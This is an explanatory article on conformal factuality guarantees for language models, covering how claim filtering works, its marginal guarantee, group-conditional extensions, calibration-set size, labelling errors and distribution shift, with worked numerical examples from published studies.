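# The limits of Christopher Mohri's conformal factuality guarantees for language models

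## What does conformal factuality promise, and how does it work?

Conformal factuality is a method for deleting doubtful statements from a large language model's output so that what remains contains no false statements, with a probability the user chooses beforehand. Stanford computer scientists Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto presented it at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled past cases to set a cut-off that holds for a new case with a chosen probability, without needing a model of the data.

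Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader often cannot tell an invented detail from a true one. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of late 2025 on deliberately hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding. It checked whether the models' cited sources supported their answers in the first three fields, and looked for invented packages and functions in code. The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, failed about 30% of the time on average, and 60% without search. Newer models do better, at least on their makers' tests. OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, against 12.2% for its predecessor (The Next Web, *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026).

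Mohri and Hashimoto wanted users to be able to set a language model's error rate in advance, rather than measure an average afterwards. They named health, law and robotics as fields where safe use requires this. They also wanted the method to work with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect, so it uses only the text that a model produces.

### The filter, step by step

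The model first answers the question as usual. The method then splits the answer into claims, small statements that a person can judge true or false one at a time. In Mohri and Hashimoto's example, a sentence about Abraham Lincoln yields three claims, about his birthplace (wrongly given as Idaho), his notable job, and what he was best known for. The method gives each claim a confidence score, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true. It keeps the claims that score above a threshold and deletes the rest. Finally, it merges the kept claims into readable prose.

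In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did nearly all of this work. It wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the claims that were left, following a short written instruction at each step. It also supplied the confidence scores, which Mohri and Hashimoto obtained in two ways. In the simpler method, they asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each claim from 0, for matters so obscure that hardly anyone could know them, to 1, for obvious facts. In the other, called frequency scoring, GPT-4 answered the same question five more times with some randomness, then counted how often those answers supported the claim. The idea is that made-up claims tend to change from one attempt to the next, so a claim that recurs is more likely to be correct.

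The guarantee holds however bad either kind of score is, even if the scores are drawn at random. But with bad scores, the filter deletes far more true claims.

### Why a less specific answer is safer

The theory behind the filter starts by defining an answer y as correct if the reference facts, written y\*, entail it, meaning that anyone who accepts the reference facts must also accept the answer. For the question of where Lincoln was born, the paper's reference is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". That entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" and the vaguer "Lincoln was born in the United States", but not "Lincoln was born in Idaho". The reference can be a written model answer or something as broad as everything a fact-checker could find through Google, provided someone can decide, yes or no, whether it supports a given claim.

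Conformal prediction usually produces a set of candidates, say three possible diagnoses for a patient, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. This fails for open-ended text because there are too many possible texts to score, and a set large enough to meet the guarantee would be too large to read. Mohri and Hashimoto instead let each answer y represent the set E(y) of all statements that entail y, so the set never has to be written out. The reference facts belong to E(y) exactly when y is correct, so a guarantee that the set contains the reference is also a guarantee that the answer is correct.

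A vaguer answer has a larger set, because more statements entail it. For example, every address in Kentucky entails "Kentucky", but only addresses in one town entail "Hodgenville". Deleting a claim makes an answer less specific, so it cannot make the answer less likely to be correct. Deleting every claim leaves an empty answer, which the method counts as correct because it asserts nothing and any reference entails it. The proof needs the empty answer to count as correct so that every answer, however bad, has some safe threshold.

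### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from a calibration set of n questions with the model's answers, in which people have labelled every claim true or false. For each answer, the method records the highest confidence score given to any false claim. This score is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim from that answer. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value because it needed no filtering.

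Let α be the error rate the user permits. The target level, 1 − α, is then the probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n numbers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

For example, if nine calibration answers have the numbers 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the permitted error rate is α = 0.2, then (n+1)(1−α) = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest number, 0.80. When a new answer has four claims that score 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, the filter keeps the first two and deletes the others, whether or not they are true. It would delete every claim in an answer whose highest score was 0.75. At α = 0.5, the threshold would be the fifth smallest number, 0.50, and the filter would keep three of the four claims.

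The size of the calibration set limits how strict a target the user can choose. The smallest α the theorem allows with n answers is 1/(n+1), which is 0.1 for nine answers. A 95% target would require the tenth smallest of nine numbers, which doesn't exist.

### The theorem

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that their joint probability does not depend on their order. In practice the new question must be statistically like the questions in the calibration set. If that holds, Mohri and Hashimoto prove that

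P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α,

and, under further conditions, that the same probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound follows from a counting argument, which the nine answers can illustrate. The new answer also has a highest score among its false claims, but we don't know that score because nobody has labelled its claims. If the ten cases are exchangeable, the unknown score has a one in ten chance of holding each rank among the ten scores. In any of the eight lowest ranks, it is below the threshold of 0.80, so the filter removes every false claim in the new answer. The chance of success is therefore at least eight in ten. In general, it is at least ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is no less than 1 − α because rounding up never makes a number smaller.

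The proof uses only the ranks of the numbers, not the quality of the model or the subject of the questions. It is therefore almost unchanged from the proof for standard conformal prediction.

The upper bound comes from the same count, because rounding up adds less than one to the rank and so less than 1/(n+1) to the probability. It shows that the threshold is not needlessly cautious. With 99 calibration answers, correctness exceeds the target by at most one percentage point. But this bound applies only if raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. Deleting claims satisfies that condition as long as the merging step neither adds nor drops a claim. The labelling shortcut depends on the same assumption, because annotators judge each claim once and assume that merging preserves its meaning. Otherwise, they have to judge the merged text for each possible set of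 deletions.

The theorem also assumes that no two calibration answers share a number. But all answers without a false claim share the lowest value, and when there are many of them, correctness can be well above the upper bound. For example, if a model is already right 78% of the time, asking for 60% correctness does not reduce it to 60%.

### A promise about whole answers

The theorem's probability applies to the filtered answer as a whole. A target of 80% means that, on average, at least four answers in five contain no false claims, not that 80% of claims are true. Suppose a model writes answers of ten claims, each true with probability 95% independently of the others. Then 95% of its claims are true, but only about 60% of its answers are free of error. A long biography with one wrong date counts as a failure, as does one that is entirely invented, and the theorem sets no limit on how bad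 the failing answers may be.

This also means that the permitted error rate α is not comparable with most published hallucination rates. For law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues report the share of claims that failed their check, which is usually much lower than the share of answers with at least one failed claim.

Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a weaker variant, which guarantees with probability 1 − α that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. They tried fractions between 70% and 90%, depending on the type of question. This deleted fewer claims, but they judged the gain small, and the paper's main results use the strict version.

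### The 2024 experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three existing collections. FActScore consists of requests for short biographies of people, many of them obscure. Natural Questions contains real queries to Google's search engine. MATH contains mathematics problems, for which each step of a solution counted as a claim. They labelled all the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in labels that paid online workers had produced for earlier studies. They sorted the claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and checked the factual judgements with Google. They then treated factual and subjective claims as true and the rest as false.

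Mohri and Hashimoto tested whether the theorem held in practice. They randomly split each collection into 25 questions for calibration and 25 for testing, repeated this a thousand times, and found that correctness closely followed the target level. This suggests that the implementation works, but the result was expected, because randomly splitting a single collection makes the cases exchangeable, which the theorem assumes.

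In the paper's headline results, filtering raised the share of GPT-4's answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% for MATH, while keeping most of the original claims. The introduction gives the 30% starting point for biographies, but the results section puts it nearer 25%, with about half of the claims surviving at the 80% level. Each collection has 50 answers, so one answer changes a percentage by two points, and none of these figures is very precise. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 several times since. The theorem also applies to newer models, but the starting points and the amount of deletion have to be measured again for each.

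In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to find the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It correctly worked out the first and third terms as i, but also gave i for the middle term, which should be −i, and so arrived at 3i instead of i. At a target level of 90%, the filter removed the faulty step and the conclusion that rested on it, leaving the user with i + i⁻²⁵ + i, a correct partial solution with one term still to work out. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a biography of a man named Luis Guillermo Rivera, whom it described as a Colombian high jumper, and the filter removed every claim at the 80% level. The merging step, which had instructions for this case, produced a note expressing uncertainty about the details and recommending a search engine, which also counts as a correct output.

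Mohri and Hashimoto conceded that the guarantee holds only on average over questions, so correctness for a single subject or user may differ widely from the target. They also conceded that it holds only on average over draws of the calibration set, so correctness may miss the target when one small set is reused, and that the guarantee can fail altogether once the questions people ask have changed.

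## Does the guarantee hold for a particular question or group of users?

Statisticians call a guarantee like Mohri and Hashimoto's marginal because it holds only on average over questions. Suppose 90% of questions are about well-known subjects, and 96% of the filtered answers to them contain no false claim. For the other 10%, which are about obscure subjects, the figure is 36%. The average is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%, so the filter meets a 90% target, but someone who asks only about obscure subjects would find a false claim in 64% of the answers.

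Problems arise because the method applies one threshold to every question. False claims score above it and remain in the answer where the model is often confidently wrong. The threshold is also higher than necessary where the model is reliable, so true claims are deleted for no benefit.

### Why no filter can promise this for every question

A conditional guarantee would serve users better. It holds within a given group of questions or, in its strictest form, for each question. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) concluded that the strictest form usually cannot be achieved. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) start from the same conclusion, that the strictest form is impossible without assumptions about the data, and look for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

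To see why, take a new question, which is almost certainly not in the calibration set, and suppose every claim in the model's answer is false. To meet a 90% guarantee for this question, the filter must delete the whole answer at least 90% of the time. The calibration set and the answer would be the same if every claim were true, so the filter must delete the answer just as often in that case. The same applies to every other question that the calibration set is unlikely to contain. A filter that deleted the whole answer at random 90% of the time would meet the guarantee, and no filter could do much better.

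The formal result concerns cases described by continuous features, such as a patient's exact weight, so that no case ever recurs. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) states that any method with the strict guarantee must then produce a trivial prediction set. In Mohri and Hashimoto's theory, the trivial set contains every possible statement and corresponds to an empty answer.

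### Guarantees for groups

This argument doesn't apply to a group named in advance, because the calibration set can contain many of its members. The simplest approach is to compute a separate threshold for each group from that group's labelled answers. The counting argument behind the theorem then works within each group. But this splits the labelled data into small portions, and it fails when a question belongs to several groups.

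Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to pool the data. Let C be 1 if the filtered answer to a question X is correct and 0 if it is not. An exact guarantee for every question is equivalent to

E[f(X) · (C − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f.

Each f weights the questions in some way, and the equation requires correctness to average 1 − α under that weighting. No useful method can satisfy it for every f, so the user chooses a limited family of functions. If f is constant, the result is the marginal guarantee. If the family includes a function for each group that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the guarantee holds for each group, even where groups overlap.

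The method then fits a threshold that varies with the features of the question. Each calibration answer is represented by the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The fit applies a penalty of 1 − α per unit when this score is above the threshold and α per unit when it is below. Raising one group's threshold slightly reduces the penalty at a rate of 1 − α for each score above it and increases the penalty at a rate of α for each score below it. These changes balance when a false claim remains in a share α of the group's answers because its score is above the threshold.

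### Famous and obscure people

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied this approach to filtering claims. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write short biographies of 8,516 people sampled from Wikipedia. Labelling so many by hand would have cost too much, so a language model judged each claim against Wikipedia passages. In each of 200 trials, they calibrated on 5,890 biographies and tested on 2,500. They compared error rates across five bands of popularity, from people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views in January 2023 to those whose pages had over a million.

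With Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold, the error rate varied with the subject's popularity. Cherian and colleagues used a threshold that changed smoothly with page views. It held the error rate at the target for both famous and obscure subjects by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones.

In this experiment, however, an answer counted as a success if it contained at most three false claims. The researchers relaxed the standard because the confidence scores were poor predictors of whether claims in biographies were true. When they allowed no false claims and adjusted the guaranteed probability to preserve the text, that probability rarely exceeded 50%. The group-wise method's guarantee therefore held as well for obscure people as for others, but it was much weaker than Mohri and Hashimoto's.

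Cherian and colleagues plotted the error rates but didn't print the numbers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives numbers for a sample of 2,000 of the same biographies, this time allowing no false claims. At an 80% target, the single threshold gave correct answers for 74% of the least-viewed people and 85% of the most-viewed. Cherian and colleagues' method gave 79% and 81%, nearly closing a gap that was already far smaller than in the invented example above. At a 95% target the gap almost vanished, but the single threshold kept only about 1% of claims, and empty answers count as correct.

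### Better scores and weaker promises

Meeting the target on hard questions requires deleting more from their answers, so Cherian and colleagues also tested two ways to delete less. They used medical questions from four public collections, again with answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In these tests, an answer had to contain no false claims. A language model labeled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and some of the reference answers were also machine-written.

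One repair was a better confidence score. It combined four signals:

- how often the claim recurred when the model answered again
- the model's stated confidence in the claim
- the claim's position in the answer
- the probability the model gave to replying "true" when asked about the claim

An algorithm adjusted the weights to keep as many claims as possible. At a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% with the first signal alone to 39%, without weakening the guarantee.

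The algorithm enforced the conditional guarantee while it adjusted the weights. In a simulation, an earlier algorithm that enforced only the marginal guarantee sometimes produced narrower prediction ranges but did extremely badly on the most variable cases. Tuning a filter to keep more text can therefore make it less reliable on hard questions even while its average reliability meets the target.

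The other repair lowers the promised probability for each question until about 70% of the claims can stay. The researchers used separate data to learn how far to lower it for each kind of question, and kept it between 50% and 90%. They then calibrated the thresholds so that, for example, among answers with a promised probability of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% are free of false claims. In the tests, the promised probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and roughly matched the observed rates.

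In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" It replied that adults aged 50 and older typically get two doses, two to six months apart, once in a lifetime. The filter deleted nearly all of this answer when it used the original frequency score and a fixed 90% guarantee, but kept almost all of it with the improved score and a 63% guarantee.

An accurate 63% is useful because the raw answer sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and a clinic could use the number to decide which answers a pharmacist should check. But there is still a 37% chance that at least one statement is false, with no indication of which. Since the filter removed so little, the patient gets roughly the original answer with a warning. The 63% is also an average over answers with similar promised probabilities, so it is not the probability for this particular question.

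The user also no longer sets the error rate, which was the purpose of the original method. Noh and colleagues argue that a varying error rate is unsuitable for high-stakes work. They compared the level-lowering method with their own, which had a fixed 90% target, after adjusting it to keep about as many biography claims. The level-lowering method kept 26% of claims, and 72% of its answers were correct. Their method kept 28% of claims, and 90% of its answers were correct. The 72% doesn't violate the level-lowering method's guarantee, which was for less than 90%, but it is a poor result for a similar amount of text.

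### People who belong to several groups

Page views put each person in exactly one band, but groups based on nationality, sex and occupation can overlap. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested the filter on overlapping groups. They had two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, write biographies of 8,541 people from Natural Questions. They grouped the people by nationality, sex or gender, whether they played professional sport, whether they had an entry in the film database IMDb, and how many facts the public database Wikidata held about them. Using these attributes singly and in pairs, they formed 77 groups.

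Across all biographies, the filters met their targets almost exactly. Within groups, the average distance from the target reached ten percentage points in some settings. This average includes both groups that beat the target and groups that fell short, so a large distance shows uneven treatment but not necessarily harm.

At a 90% target the differences were milder. Liu and Wu list the five groups that a group-wise correction helped most. Mohri and Hashimoto's method missed the target for these groups by 3 to 4 points on average, and the correction reduced the gap to about 2. The correction helped more with a variant that predicts the threshold from all the confidence scores in an answer. For Mistral's biographies of people with few Wikidata entries, this variant missed the target by 6.6 points before the correction and 1.2 after. Some other groups ended up further from the target, though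 usually by less than a point. The corrected filters kept about as many claims per biography as before.

Noh and colleagues' own method depends heavily on its scores. It computes a separate threshold for each group and has three larger open models estimate the probability that each claim is true. It multiplies these probabilities, starting with the most likely claim, and stops adding claims when the product falls below the threshold. For example, three claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 give about 0.77. This estimates the chance that all three are true, assuming their errors are independent, but the guarantee holds even if the estimate is wrong.

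At an 80% target, this method kept 36% of the claims about the least-viewed people and 51% of those about the most-viewed, so obscure people still got shorter biographies. Cherian and colleagues' method kept 18% and 20%, and the single threshold kept 3% and 2%. Part of the gain comes from the stronger models used for scoring, so these figures do not show the effect of the group thresholds alone.

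### Choosing the groups

The guarantee covers only groups that someone chose before calibration. Noh and colleagues tested Cherian and colleagues' method on medical questions sorted by what the asker wanted. At an 80% target, it was correct for 76% of requests for information and 85% of requests for advice on what to do. Noh and colleagues attribute this to the features used to set the threshold, which they say were too simple to capture the distinction. In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) learn the groups from the calibration data instead of fixing them by hand. They tested this on classification and regression, not on language models, and a group found this way may not match one that a hospital or regulator cares about.

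The experiments on language models also grouped answers by the subject, source or wording of the question, never by who asked it. They therefore don't measure how much correctness varies between users, which was part of Mohri and Hashimoto's original warning.

Small groups are hard to protect because they supply few labelled answers. Setting a separate threshold for a group with a 95% target requires at least 19 labelled answers from that group. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one false claim made with high confidence can make the filter remove every claim from most of the group's answers. In Cherian and colleagues' biographies, the least-viewed band made up 1.5% of the data, or roughly 88 of the 5,890 calibration cases. Liu and Wu left out groups that made up less than 5% of the test set. When they repeated their study on a smaller set of 683 people, 546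 of them used for calibration, the group-wise methods brought no improvement.

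## What must the calibration data be like for the guarantee to hold?

Making a calibration set is slow because someone has to judge every claim in every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto present their method's need for few labelled answers as an advantage, and the theorem holds with only 50. But a threshold based on 50 answers can be well off its target, and even a large calibration set is misleading if its labels are wrong or if the questions or the system have since changed.

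### How many answers to label

The allowed error rate α must be at least 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration answers, so 50 answers support a factuality target of at most about 98%. A 99% target needs at least 99 answers, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999. With only the minimum number of answers, the single most confident mistake in the calibration data sets the threshold.

Less strict targets are affected by Mohri and Hashimoto's second concession, that the guarantee is an average over draws of the calibration set. A developer normally draws one set and applies the threshold computed from it to every later question. If the set happens to contain few confident mistakes, the threshold will be too low until the developer replaces it.

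Suppose 100 hospitals each label 50 answers to questions from the same large pool, and each sets a threshold for a 90% target. On average across the hospitals, about 90% of the filtered answers contain no false claim, but the figure is below 90% at about 43 hospitals and below 85% at about 11.

These numbers come from a distribution that Vovk derived in 2012. Let the true level of a threshold be the share of correct answers it would give over an endless run of new questions. Each calibration answer has a number, the highest score among its false claims. Replace that number with the share of all possible answers whose numbers are lower. If the cases are independent and no two numbers are equal, these shares fall evenly at random between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n numbers, so its true level is the k-th smallest of n such random shares. That quantity follows a Beta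 distribution:

true level ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Across calibration sets, mean coverage is k/(n+1), where n is the number of labelled answers and k is the rank of the score used as the threshold. This is at least 1 − α, as the theorem guarantees. With 50 answers and a 90% target, k is 46, mean coverage is 90.2% and the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the standard deviation is about 1 point. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as α(1−α)/(n+2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many labelled answers.

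Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. At a 90% target, the true level is then typically between 88% and 92%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated that a developer needs 128 labelled answers to be 95% sure that the true level is within 5 points of a 90% target, and 3,448 to be 95% sure that it is within 1 point.

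Across Mohri and Hashimoto's random splits into 25 calibration and 25 test answers, correctness had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of this is test noise, since each test answer is worth 4 points. Marques's formula that includes test noise predicts a standard deviation of about 7 points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target, so the reported figure is consistent with the theory. Without test noise, the predictions would be about 5 and 8 points.

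A developer who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use can choose a higher one. With 50 answers and a 90% target, the standard method takes the fifth-highest number. Taking the second-highest instead gives a 97% chance that the true level is at least 90%. The higher threshold also deletes more, because it is the one the standard method would use for a target of about 96%.

### Who decides what is false

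The theorem treats the labels as the truth. Mohri and Hashimoto note that it works with any labeller, including subject experts, paid online workers and automated fact-checkers, so "no false claim" means no claim that the chosen labeller would have rejected.

Their own rules accept subjective claims, which makes the filter more lenient, since a biography can praise its subject at length and still count as correct. They also reject unverifiable claims, which makes the filter stricter because some of those claims may be true. Another team could reasonably have chosen different rules.

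People also disagree when they apply the same rules. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students judged 200 claims from biographies and agreed on only 73% of them. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano, which labelled the claims in the rest of the study, agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model was about as good a judge as a person. But the two students would have produced quite different calibration sets, especially since one rejected claim makes a whole answer incorrect.

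Random labelling errors are less dangerous than they might seem. In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) tested their effect on a filter for models that describe images. The filter limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. They aimed for at most 10% but could formally guarantee only 17%. They took 400 photo descriptions by the open model LLaVA-1.5, flipped some of the true and false labels at random, recalculated the threshold and tested it against unflipped labels.

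| Labels flipped | False claims among those kept | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | under 0.1% | 77% |

The errors made the filter stricter but did not make it unsafe. Most high-scoring claims are true, so random labelling errors among them mark more true claims as false than false claims as true. The calibration set then seems to contain many confident mistakes, which raises the threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto's method should be even more sensitive to these errors, because it depends on the highest-scoring false claim in each answer. If an answer has ten true claims and the labeller gets 5% of labels wrong at random, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is labelled false.

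*SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern with a method that decides when to accept a language model's choice between two answers. Flipping up to 20% of the calibration labels never pushed the error rate above its 10% limit, but with 20% flipped, the method often accepted almost none of the model's choices.

Labelling errors that mostly run in one direction can break the guarantee. In the earlier example, the nine calibration answers had the numbers 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and the threshold for an 80% target was the eighth smallest, 0.80. If the only false claim in each of the last three answers repeats a popular myth that the labeller believes, those answers appear to have no false claims and move to the bottom of the ranking. The eighth smallest number is then 0.50, which correct labels would have given for a target of only 50%. A test with the same labeller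 would not reveal the problem, because the labeller would accept the myth again.

This is a particular risk when a language model labels the claims, since it may have learned the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the answers. Checking claims against a reliable reference text reduces the risk. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could make the threshold too low, but they tested only randomly flipped labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled some of their data, and a person who reviewed 372 of these claims agreed with 86% of the labels. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the labels make the threshold too low, because accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one lower the rate equally but have opposite effects on the threshold.

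### When the questions or the system change

Mohri and Hashimoto's third concession was that the guarantee may fail when conditions change. The counting argument requires the new answer's number to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration numbers. Whether it is depends on the question and on every step after it. Asking for longer answers produces more claims, and so more chances for a false one to score highly. A new claim splitter may divide the same text differently. New users may ask about more obscure subjects, and a new model may make fewer mistakes but repeat them more consistently.

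If only the scoring method changes, the developer can rescore the old claims and keep their labels. Changing the answers or how they are split into claims produces new claims, which need new labels. This is inconvenient with commercial models, because the provider may update them. Atabuzzaman and colleagues state that further training or a new model version requires recalibration.

Even a change of settings can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested ordinary conformal sets of candidate answers, with a 90% target, on multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions and models fixed and changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the quantization, which reduces numerical precision to save memory.

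In one test, eight small models answered difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro at a low temperature and 4-bit precision. On average, the prediction sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings, and 63.9% when it used others. On a collection of commands for mobile devices, the average stayed within a few percentage points of the target. These tests scored the options by the model's own probabilities, which temperature changes directly, so the drop may not be the same size when filtering claims. But temperature could also affect frequency scoring. Repeated answers are more alike at a lower temperature, so a false claim is more likely to recur and get a high score.

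Chen and colleagues tested whether a developer can calibrate one model with another model's answers. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer questions from the three collections that Mohri and Hashimoto used, using a reference text. They set the threshold from either 50 of Qwen's own answers or Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 labelled GPT-4 answers. When they used the GPT-4 answers, correctness could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the shortfall was large for mathematics. Some scoring methods that compare each claim with the reference text avoided this shortfall, but they deleted many more true claims and were less reliable in repeat tests with two other small models.

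Chen and colleagues concluded that switching the model can be enough to break exchangeability, but their test also changed other things. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the GPT-4 claims themselves, while gpt-5-nano labelled Qwen's. The two sets of claims also came from different splitters, and GPT-4 answered without a reference text. The change of labeller could explain some of the shortfall, since people and gpt-5-nano often disagreed. The test is good evidence against borrowing a calibration set, but it does not isolate the effect of changing the model.

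Their next test changed only the answers. They used gpt-5-nano to replace 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and kept a replacement only if the model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. They left the calibration set unchanged. Correctness dropped sharply as the replacement rate rose, and for mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%.

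This test is severe because replacing each claim with a probability of 10% puts at least one new false claim into about 65% of ten-claim answers, and because the selection favours claims that are hard to detect. The result is a warning about misleading material getting into answers, and is not an estimate of what happens when users' questions gradually change.

Chen and colleagues then also inserted false claims into the calibration set, while keeping the rate in the test answers at 25%. With a rate of 10% in the calibration set, correctness was still far below the target. A rate of 25% met the target, as the theorem predicts, because the calibration and test answers were alike again. A rate of 50% also met it but deleted more claims than necessary. A developer would have to guess the future rate, and a high guess would delete too much. Even when the rates matched, many more answers came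 out empty than when neither set contained inserted claims.

### Adjusting for a known change

When the mix of questions changes, a developer may be able to reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without labels from the new setting. The method converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. Each calibration question gets a weight wᵢ, which estimates how much more common questions like it are in the new setting than in the calibration set.

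Applied to the claim filter, the threshold would be the smallest t for which

(total weight of answers whose number is at most t) ≥ (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ + λ).

The extra weight λ stands for the new answer, whose number is unknown. Lin and colleagues set λ to the largest of the other weights. If every weight is 1, this is the original rule, and λ is the 1 in n + 1.

In the example with nine answers, suppose the four with the highest numbers are about obscure people and get a weight of 2, while the others get 1. The weights add up to 13, and λ adds 2 to make 15. At an 80% target, the answers at or below the threshold need a total weight of at least 12. Those up to 0.80 total only 11, so the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95. If a few cases have most of the total weight, no threshold may satisfy the rule, and the filter has to delete everything.

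Lin and colleagues tested their method with 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction, several models fell below the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. Reweighting raised median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls rarer, while the sets of options grew only modestly.

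Lin and colleagues' method does not fully restore the guarantee. In their theorem, the guarantee is 1 − α minus a penalty that depends on how much the scores differ between the old and new settings. A developer cannot measure that difference without labels from the new setting. The method also needs a batch of new questions in advance. They did not test it on open-ended answers, which they say would require new scores and new ways of evaluating the results.

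Reweighting cannot help when the scores change but the questions do not. Hu and Su (2026) found this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, where coverage fell from 90% to 74% after models saw other AI agents agree on a wrong answer. A model update or a new temperature setting can cause the same kind of failure. If the developer knows the possible settings in advance, they can calibrate for each and use the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser found that this restored 90% coverage in nearly all their tests, though it produced larger prediction sets.

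To detect changes that nobody anticipated, the developer has to keep labelling new answers. If the true rate of correct answers is still 90%, a developer who checks 100 filtered answers will usually find between 84 and 96 correct. A check of this size would almost always detect a fall to 75%, but would miss a fall to 85% more often than not.

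## How much useful content survives the filtering?

A filter can meet its factuality target exactly and still leave the user with very little information. GPT-4 wrote a biography of Zelma Wilson that gave her dates, called her a pioneer of solar energy in architecture and named two of her buildings. At an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter cut it to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." The filter reduced an answer about Luis Guillermo Rivera, the supposed high jumper, to advice to use a search engine. Someone who asked about episode 10 of a Filipino soap opera got the same advice.

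Other answers stayed informative. The biography of the baseball player Jesse Foppert kept his date and place of birth, his position, both of his teams, his injuries and his later coaching. It lost only a remark that he had been a top prospect. Most of the biographies fell between these extremes and lost about half of their claims. Filtering removed fewer claims where GPT-4 was more reliable. Deleting about a quarter of the claims for Natural Questions, or a tenth for MATH, raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

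Retention is only a rough measure of usefulness because it counts every claim equally. One filtered answer about the basketball player Donovan Mitchell makes two claims, that he is a person and that he was the 13th pick in the 2017 NBA draft. The answer would be useless without his draft position, but readers would lose nothing if the filter removed the claim that he is a person. The guarantee doesn't account for this difference either, since an answer counts as correct even if it contains only the claim that Mitchell is a person, or no claims at all.

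### Why the confidence score matters

The theorem holds for any confidence score, so a bad score makes the filter delete more true claims but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Suppose every answer contains exactly one false claim and the scores are random. To remove the false claim from 90% of answers, the threshold must be higher than 90% of the scores that false claims receive. True claims are scored the same way, so the filter deletes 90% of them as well. If every answer contains three false claims, all three must fall below the threshold in 90% of answers. Each false claim must then fall below it about 96.5% of the time, so only about 3.5% of true claims survive.

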